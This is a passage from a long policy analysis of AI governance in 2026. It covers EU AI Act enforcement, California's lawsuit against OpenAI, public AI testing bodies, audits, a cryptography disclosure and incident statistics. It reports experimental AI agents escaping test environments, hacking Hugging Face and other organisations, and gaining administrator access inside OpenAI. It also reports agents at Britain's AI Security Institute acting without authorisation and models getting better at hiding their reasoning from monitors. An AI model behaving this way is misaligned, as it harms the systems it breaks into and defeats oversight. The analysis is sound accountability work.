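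The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent loose on the internet is in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned the escape. A bigger difficulty for OpenAI is that only one of the two models in the July test was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The exemption is for work done before a model goes on sale, so it is harder to apply to one already on sale. OpenAI could answer that the version under test, with its usual safeguards removed, differed from the released product.

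OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three unnamed organisations shortly before the Commission gained its power to fine. A company might argue that the Commission can't penalise earlier conduct, but that defence would be weaker if the company's risk assessment was still inadequate in the autumn.

The Commission's reading seems better for risk assessment, because it gives effect to the word "development". It is less convincing for incident reports, since an escape must cause one of the listed harms to be reportable under either reading of the exemption. No court has ruled on either point.

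### The AI Office's first requests

On 30 July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response to the attack on Hugging Face had been "silence". Officials were already in contact with both developers, but they told the public nothing until the next day. The Commission had also given the AI Office 38 more staff and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

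The AI Office used its new powers within the month, sending its first formal requests for information. Lawyers give different dates for the requests, with Mondaq giving 29 August and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* giving 24 August. The earlier date is very probably right, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in dealings with the AI Office, saw the process at first hand.

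Some of the requests were unrelated to the incidents. More than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data had to supply them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. Other requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission told a panel of scientific advisers on 9 October that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models can't escape. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

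OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about the break-ins themselves. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin adds that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company, probably a general one in August and a specific one in October. It dates the replies to 24 November.

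On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. On 6 December, the Commission was still saying only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Four months into enforcement, the AI Office had asked many questions but opened no formal case. That is a reasonable pace for a new regulator facing an unsettled legal question, but slow compared with the developers, who tested and released several new models in the same period. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the non-profit that also scores companies' safety frameworks, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also has to consider Washington. President Trump had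 already accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena later that month. On 16 November he sued the company and the foundation that controls it, making California the first state to sue over the AI cyberattacks.

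Bonta did not base the case on SB 53. The complaint's caption cites two provisions much older than frontier AI: section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code (the Unfair Competition Law) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance. The opening pages, where the state summarises its case, don't mention SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California argues that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that experimental models were tested under strict control and with constant oversight. The state also objects to the agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. In principle, it could use a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful. SB 53 penalises large developers that break their published safety frameworks, and California's allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies could support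 such a claim.

To prove public nuisance, the state has to show an interference with a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. Unlike the deception claim, the nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, so it would also apply to a developer that had said nothing about safety.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that appears in the complaint. Bonta then described the attack on Hugging Face as "only one of 80 known incidents". But International Business Times UK points out that these are losses of control reported by the company, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent can ignore its limits without breaking into anyone's computer. If the complaint is accurate, some of the cases were serious, including one in which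 groups of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

The dispute is partly about how many of the 80 were like that. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company responded to his subpoenas with some publicly available information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. It had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Pusateri also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI company had identified.

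Both sides could be right about disclosure, since OpenAI may have published a great deal about the Hugging Face incident and very little about the other losses of control. OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out is partly fair. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes, and by September Bonta's office was looking at Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But other companies' failures don't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what it said about its own tests.

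The money at stake may be modest. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A judge could also count misleading statements to customers separately, which could make the total much larger. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices and to issue an order governing how the company tests its models. That order would matter most, because it would give one American court more say over a frontier company's internal testing than any existing AI statute gives a regulator.

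### What each view has to explain

People who think AI governance works adequately can explain well what happened after each incident came to light. Hugging Face stopped the attack. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. OpenAI searched its old records, found breaches in Australia that it could have kept secret, and cut its research environments off from the live internet. It added monitoring that, it says, would have caught the Australian activity. It also sent Brussels a report that it may not have been required to send. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, fifteen attorneys general demanded that it preserve its records, and within four months California sued under existing law. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience predicts much of this.

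Detection is harder for defenders to explain. No regulator appears to have found any of the four incidents. OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face as it happened, and found the June breach only because another victim came forward. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. Defenders also have to account for the 80 losses of control. The public knows the details of only a few, and learned those mostly from the company that had the most to lose.

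Critics who think governance is too weak for the largest risks have to explain why so little harm followed. Their best answer is that the agents' tasks limited the damage. Agents looking up health statistics don't need patient records, but equally capable agents with a different task might. This is plausible, but it is a forecast that the record so far can't confirm.

Critics also have to explain why companies sometimes told regulators more than the law clearly required. Fear of enforcement may be part of the reason. OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face attack shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine the company, while the Australians waited about four weeks for an email about the attack that affected them. Two cases can't prove a pattern, and the difference could also be explained by the Hugging Face attack already being public when the Australian one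 wasn't. But if the threat of a fine did make the difference, critics should count that as a success for the AI Act.

These events give limited support to the view that AI governance favours the industry. OpenAI did not have to file a report under SB 53's thresholds, but nothing in these events shows that companies asked for those thresholds. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, offers stronger evidence. According to The Next Web, he noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

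California brought its case under statutes that apply to any business, so opponents of AI-specific rules can say that general law was enough. But they also want rules that a company can read in advance, and public nuisance law gives little advance guidance. A developer can look up what SB 53 counts as an incident, but it can't learn whether its test environment is good enough to avoid being a nuisance until an agent escapes and a judge weighs the harm against the value of the research.

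California's case also can't fill the gap in reporting, because it concerns one company and began after the attack was public. The state will publish its first yearly summary of incident reports in 2027. If officials keep reading SB 53 as they did after the attack on Hugging Face, developers won't have to report similar attacks, and the summary could leave them out.

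## Whether outside overseers have the skill, access and independence they need

Officials heard about the best-documented AI agent incidents of 2026 from the developers or the victims, and had to decide how much to believe. To check a company's account, an overseer needs people who understand frontier models, access to the models and the records, and enough independence to report unwelcome findings. It also needs the power to act, or contact with someone who has it.

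### Public testers in Washington, London and Brussels

| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million to $11 million a year | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Comes from the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Part of a 93-position AI programme at its parent agency | More than 100 technical staff | Gained 38 in 2026 |
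| Access to models | By agreement with the company | By agreement with the company | Can demand documents and evaluate models on the EU market |
| Power to act on findings | None | None | Can fine, order corrections, and restrict or withdraw a model |

CAISI's budget is small for a body that is supposed to test every leading model for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Congress allocated it $10 million for 2026, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), while its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the figure at $11 million and the think tank IFP at $15 million. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the budget is about one-eighth of what Britain spends, even though Britain has far fewer AI companies to test.

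The Trump administration has asked Congress for more resources. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for the centre and 34 new positions, including two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Most of the new staff would earn between $144,000 and $169,000, but frontier companies can pay far more. Congress hadn't granted the money by 12 November, six weeks into the financial year, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft.

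Britain's AI Security Institute has solved much of its skills problem by hiring from AI companies. It lists former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff among its leaders, and its chief technology officer, who once led OpenAI's governance team, also advises the prime minister. Those ties could make the institute gentler with former colleagues, but it is hard to see where else the expertise would come from, since few people outside the companies have worked on a frontier model. The government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit is meant to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, which was nobody's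 job during the summer.

Skilled testers can lose control of agents too. In July 2026 the institute reported 19 occasions, across ten of its own evaluation runs, when agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute deserves credit for publishing the count, but the episode shows that moving tests from a company to a government doesn't make them safe.

The institute has no statutory mandate, so a company that disliked its findings could stop submitting models. The AI Office can order an evaluation, but that power is of little use without people who can carry one out, and some researchers think the Office has too few staff for its mandate. The Commission has committed to funding an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. Until then, the Office may have to rely heavily on the companies' own tests.

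### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI's independence came into question in April 2026, when its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job within days. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in Hindustan Times, reports that some officials blamed the White House's feud with Anthropic. In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out President Trump's new order on frontier AI. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

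By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, cites a White House official who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, AP reported that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre still had no permanent leader, because the April director's replacement had resigned after a few months.

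The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force (he prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI"), had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

Critics told AP that politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. That second argument has some force. Britain's institute is also close to its prime minister, so closeness alone is a poor test of independence. The loss of published reports is more serious, because outsiders who can read them have some chance of noticing when a tester's conclusions become suspiciously mild.

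There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. But the administration had planned for public reports. In its budget submission, NIST set a target of eight published evaluations of frontier models in 2027 if Congress granted the requested increase, and four if it didn't.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. Regulatory capture also explains the episode poorly, because the pressure came from security officials while OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power. CAISSI was vulnerable partly because no statute protects it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. A statute couldn't guarantee the centre's independence, but one that required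 it to publish its reports would make it harder for officials to stop them with a phone call.

### Testers who can't enforce

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other places in this position, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on general-purpose AI. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, evaluate models, prohibit or monitor dangerous uses, and report serious incidents.

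The researchers recorded each provision separately, noting whether it was binding and whom it bound. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing. Outside experts then checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

The 101 documents kept for analysis name 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Nearly four in five existed before they took on that role, and most are ministries or regulators of particular sectors, such as banking. Only nine are classed as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, are testing institutes with no enforcement powers.

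Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but of these, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. About half of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, but these are mostly older regulators with authority over companies other than AI developers. A financial regulator can discipline a bank for using a chatbot carelessly, but it has no authority over the company that trained the model. An institute that finds a fault in the model itself can tell the developer and perhaps the public, but it cannot require the developer to fix it.

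The rules on testing have the same weakness. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, six of them in binding law. Only two of those bind the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment, thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some offer both. Most provisions name a kind of test without stating what result counts as a failure.

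One argument for separating testing from punishment is that companies may tell an institute more if it can't fine them. India's guidelines keep reports to a planned national incident database free of penalties for this reason. But the separation works only if some other body has to respond to what the testers find, and most of these jurisdictions have no law requiring that. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment even require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

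The study covers formal powers and doesn't measure whether a body has the staff or money to use them. Formal powers can also understate a government's influence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. Schwab and colleagues chose their twenty jurisdictions for variety, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also left out defence and national security, which excludes most of the work of intelligence agencies.

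### What an independent audit requires

Private auditors could fill part of the gap, because a company that hires an auditor has to show it something. How much the audit is worth depends on four things:

- who chooses and pays the auditor
- what the auditor may see
- which standard the auditor applies
- who reads the result

An audit can confirm that a company met its own safety standard without showing that the standard is adequate. Suppose a company promises to test each model for help with biological weapons and to add safeguards if it scores above 80%. The auditor confirms that the company ran the test and that the model scored 75%, so the company passes. But if a model becomes dangerous at 60%, the auditor has certified a dangerous model. To discover this, the auditor would have to question the threshold, which requires a biologist, access to the model and permission to examine more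 than whether the company kept its promise.

| | The Accord | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | The company | The company, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result |
| What the auditor may see | Unspecified | Unredacted documents, though the company may insist on on-site review and limit note-taking |
| Which standard | The company's own controls | The company's compliance with the law, including its own safety framework |
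| Who reads the result | A committee of the company's board | State authorities and the public, in redacted form |

Illinois's scheme is better than the Accord on every count except perhaps the audit standard, since both start from rules the company wrote. But Illinois's auditors will arrive more than a year after the Accord's. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the Accord sets no deadline for its auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

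Congress might add a third scheme if Representative Lori Trahan includes audits in her revised FRONTIER Act. Until she releases the full text, nobody can compare the independence or access of its auditors with that of Illinois's auditors. Under floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal minimum, Illinois could keep its audit requirement if the federal one turned out weaker.

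Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, has criticised the Accord for leaving these questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or agree a scope that left out the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of their work. These rules would bring business to firms like hers, and strict accreditation could exclude small research groups that know the models better. But her main criticism is correct, as the Accord's text shows.

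Desai also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand what models can do and how people attack them, from professional auditors, who know how to test controls and weigh evidence. Neither group is qualified to judge everything, so a serious audit probably needs both.

None of this removes the basic conflict of interest. Even in Illinois, a company that dislikes an audit can hire a different auditor the next year. A public agency could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself and charging the companies a fee. That would also give government testers a clearer role. Logan Koepke of the civil-rights group Upturn told AP that the testers' mission is unclear if companies are to hire their own evaluators. One sensible role for the testers would be to check those evaluators' work.

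### Models that are harder to monitor

An auditor with full access might still struggle to tell what a model is doing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models.

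This makes access more important, because an evaluator who sees only a model's answers and actions will miss more as models improve. Evaluators will need to examine the model's internal workings or how the company trained it, which companies guard most closely. The report is also decent evidence of the institute's independence, because the companies whose cooperation the institute needs can't have welcomed it.

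### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

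Readers of the statement couldn't check any of this, but governments could. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed after a US briefing that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat.

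So public bodies can sometimes confirm what a frontier company says about its models' discoveries, but conditions in this case were unusually favourable. Intelligence agencies have employed cryptographers for decades, so governments already had the expertise. A mathematician can also check a weakness in a code by following the argument, without access to the model that found it. Overseers have no comparable way to check a company's assurance that a model won't deceive its users.

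Despite their expertise, the agencies still depended on the companies for information. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a government knew of these weaknesses before the companies reported them. The incident definitions in the American state laws and the EU AI Act are based mostly on harm, so they probably wouldn't cover a discovery that had hurt nobody. Another developer with a similar model might have said nothing. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too.

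The US government may also have lacked a ready way to stop the work. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research, arguing that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

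The secrecy was probably right while vulnerable systems remained in use, but it meant outsiders couldn't tell how serious the findings were. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings didn't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The public also had to trust agencies with their own interests. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so it can have reasons to keep a weakness secret, though in this case it told network operators to move faster.

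## What the record of harms, benefits and costs shows

Independent overseers, strict laws and kept promises are worth having only if they lead to better results, so a more direct way to judge AI governance is to look at who gets hurt, who benefits and what the rules cost. Plenty of statistics exist, but most are far weaker than those people use to judge, say, airline safety.

### Counting incidents

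The two best-known counts of AI incidents both rely on news coverage. The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports that editors sort into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs an automated monitor that searches the news for incidents and for *hazards*, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm.

| Period | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
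|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 233 | |
| 2025 | 362 | |
| Start of 2026 | | 435 in one month |
| 2026, up to October | More than 260 | |
| Running total, early December 2026 | | About 19,565 |

The yearly figures and the monthly peak come from Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the October figure from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and the running total from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. In October the count was slightly behind the 2025 pace, but editors often add incidents long after they happen, so this doesn't show that AI became safer. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the figures for past years also keep changing.

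The OECD monitor recorded more events in one month than the database did in the whole of 2025, mainly because it includes much more. Its entries for the first two days of December include an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks that compromised 125,000 documents, a fake photograph that started a dating rumour about two South Korean actors, and a warning from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity. The monitor counts each of these as one event. Its total also fell from about 17,629, when the newest entry was dated 14 September, to about 17,048, when the newest was dated 16 September, presumably because older entries had been merged or reclassified.

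Where people look also affects what they find. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Reports of fake election videos there had prompted a search back through the local press, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. In other places hardly anyone has looked. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that even the researchers who listed Latin America's known public-sector algorithms found little or no information on whether governments were still using them.

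The incidents in the database vary just as much in severity. In the same batch, one incident involved a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona, and another was a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated.

Even a complete and consistent count of harms wouldn't give a rate, which also requires the number of times people used AI. That number has grown quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, and 88% of organisations now use AI. The invented figures below show how badly a raw count can mislead.

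| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Reported incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Reported incidents per billion uses | 200 | 100 |
| Share of incidents that reporters notice | 10% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Actual incidents per billion uses | 2,000 | 500 |

The number of people harmed stayed the same as the year before and the risk per use fell to a quarter, yet a newspaper would write that AI incidents had doubled. If reporters had instead noticed only 5% of incidents in the second year, the same 400 reports would imply 8,000 actual incidents, or 2,000 per billion uses, the same rate as the year before.

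AI companies know how much people use their products, so they could help fill in the first row. The fourth row is harder to fill in, because someone would have to search a sample of users for harm that never reached the news. A falling rate of harm wouldn't settle the question, because the total number of victims also matters. If AI use grows tenfold while the rate halves, five times as many people get hurt.

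### ChatGPT and self-harm

Individual cases can show what the rules did when harm occurred, which the totals can't. The gravest consumer cases allege that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself after months of long conversations with the chatbot. His family's lawyer says it offered to help write his farewell letter. OpenAI replied that it was not a direct cause of his death and blamed "improper use" of the product, according to News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025). A few months earlier, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations.

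In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies demanding better safeguards. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that their letter cited at least six deaths. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the claims rest on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law. The states say OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be so agreeable that it reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence. They have not yet proved these claims in court. They want penalties, damages and changes to how the chatbot treats young users. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the attorney general of Kansas said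 the states did not expect a federal law soon.

Dozens of private plaintiffs have also sued, but American product-liability law traditionally covers products, not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. In a similar case against Character.AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned particular design features. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a California court coordinated twelve of the ChatGPT cases in February, and appeal courts will probably have to settle whether chatbots are products, along with other questions. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but ruled only that the suit didn't duplicate one in state court (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The extent of a chatbot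 company's duties is also in dispute. In November, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued that it doesn't share a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

If the allegations are true, the rules did not prevent the harm. General law applied to ChatGPT from the start, but a wrongful-death suit can only come after the harm. The new state laws on frontier models would not have helped either, because their threshold for a catastrophe applies to a single incident and each suicide is a separate one.

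Legal pressure may have shortened the harm by pushing OpenAI to improve its safeguards sooner, but it is hard to tell because bad publicity was pushing the company to do the same. Ten months also passed between the attorneys general's letter and the eight lawsuits. Families whose cases depend on unsettled law could wait years for compensation.

It is also unclear how many of these people would have died anyway. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will kill themselves whatever the product tells them. Conversations with it may also have prevented other suicides, but those conversations don't lead to lawsuits or news stories.

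### Sexual images made with Grok

Grok is the chatbot built into Musk's social network X, and its harm is easier to see because it posted its images publicly. On 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini, users began asking Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. X restricted the feature on 8 January. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors, but an image can sexualise a child without nudity.

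Europe's Digital Services Act was already meant to prevent this. It requires the largest platforms to find and reduce risks in their own services. X had filed three yearly risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The legal duty to assess risk did not prevent the harm here because X decided which parts of its service to assess and no regulator corrected it in time.

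In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced a formal inquiry on 26 January, 18 days after X had restricted the feature. It had reached no decision by 3 December, which is normal for this law. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that by December the Commission had made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but fined only three companies. The Commission says that its decisions have to survive in court and that it would rather improve a service than collect a fine. That is reasonable when a company changes its product early, but less convincing when the worst of the harm is over within nine days, because deterrence then depends entirely on the prospect of a distant fine.

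Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, was also still considering its decision in October, but it had obtained more from the company by then. Ofcom had no power to investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because of gaps in how British law covers chatbots. But after talks with Ofcom, the company blocked images of real people in revealing clothes, and later stopped users in Britain from making or viewing pornographic images with the app. These restrictions may not be fully effective. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented.

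American states were slower. News' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that New Mexico sued on 1 December, a week after Virginia and Oregon. The state is seeking an injunction, the companies' profits and $5,000 for each wilful violation. European fines and American civil penalties do not automatically compensate the people in the pictures.

The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images took effect the next day, eleven months after the surge. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not enforced its existing one. That criticism looks right for X. But Ofcom's experience shows that the law can fail to cover separate chatbot apps, a gap that tougher enforcement wouldn't close.

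### Measuring the benefits

There is no public database of people whom AI has helped, so the evidence on benefits comes mostly from adoption figures and studies of particular jobs. People wouldn't use AI so widely if it did nothing for them, and Stanford HAI cites early estimates that AI's value to consumers grew substantially within a year. Economists often make such estimates by asking people how much they would want to be paid to give up a product for a month. This method measures what users gain but leaves out effects on other people, such as a woman whose photograph someone else alters with a chatbot to make her appear naked.

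The best workplace studies compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who don't. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster and did slightly worse work.

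This is good evidence about one kind of job and an early tool, but it doesn't show whether AI governance deserves any credit. Light rules might have let the company adopt the assistant sooner, but it might have adopted it just as soon under stricter ones.

### Measuring the cost of rules

The EU has published more detailed cost estimates than most governments. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of roughly 5% to 9% of the system's price. A supporting study led by the think tank CEPS estimated that setting up the quality-management system the Act requires would cost €193,000 to €330,000 from scratch. That is roughly €2,000 to €3,300 per system for a company that sells 100 high-risk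 systems, but a start-up with only one would pay more than the price of its product.

These numbers support the complaint that fixed costs burden small firms, but they are forecasts. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, so their actual cost will stay unknown for some time. When EU legislators agreed on the delay in May 2026, the European Commission predicted in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the delay would make the Act easier for businesses to implement while keeping its benefits.

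The state laws provide even less evidence. Those in New York and Illinois aren't yet in force, and Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. SB 53 has applied for eleven months, but only to a few very large developers. Writing a safety framework and sending summaries to the state must cost them very little compared with training a model.

The EU's data-protection law, GDPR, which took effect in 2018, gives some idea of what a heavy rule can do. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store before and after that date. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. These are large effects, but the study doesn't put a value on the privacy that people gained. The same law has also delayed AI products. Google's chatbot Bard reached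 the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after it reached the United States and Britain, while Google dealt with privacy regulators' questions. That delay was a much smaller loss to Europeans than a late cancer drug would be.

### Who gains and who loses at work

A total can hide who pays, and jobs for young people are a good example. Three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions.

| | Finding |
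|---|---|
| United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers |
| France | Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total headcount shows no discernible fall |
| Canada | No broad evidence that AI has substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

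The American finding comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), and the French one from the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports the Canadian one.

The findings are less contradictory than they look, because a company that stops recruiting graduates but keeps its existing staff will reduce youth hiring long before its headcount changes much. The Canadian result is the hardest to attribute to AI, because something else must have reduced hiring in the jobs AI barely affects. The same cause may also have reduced hiring in the jobs more exposed to AI.

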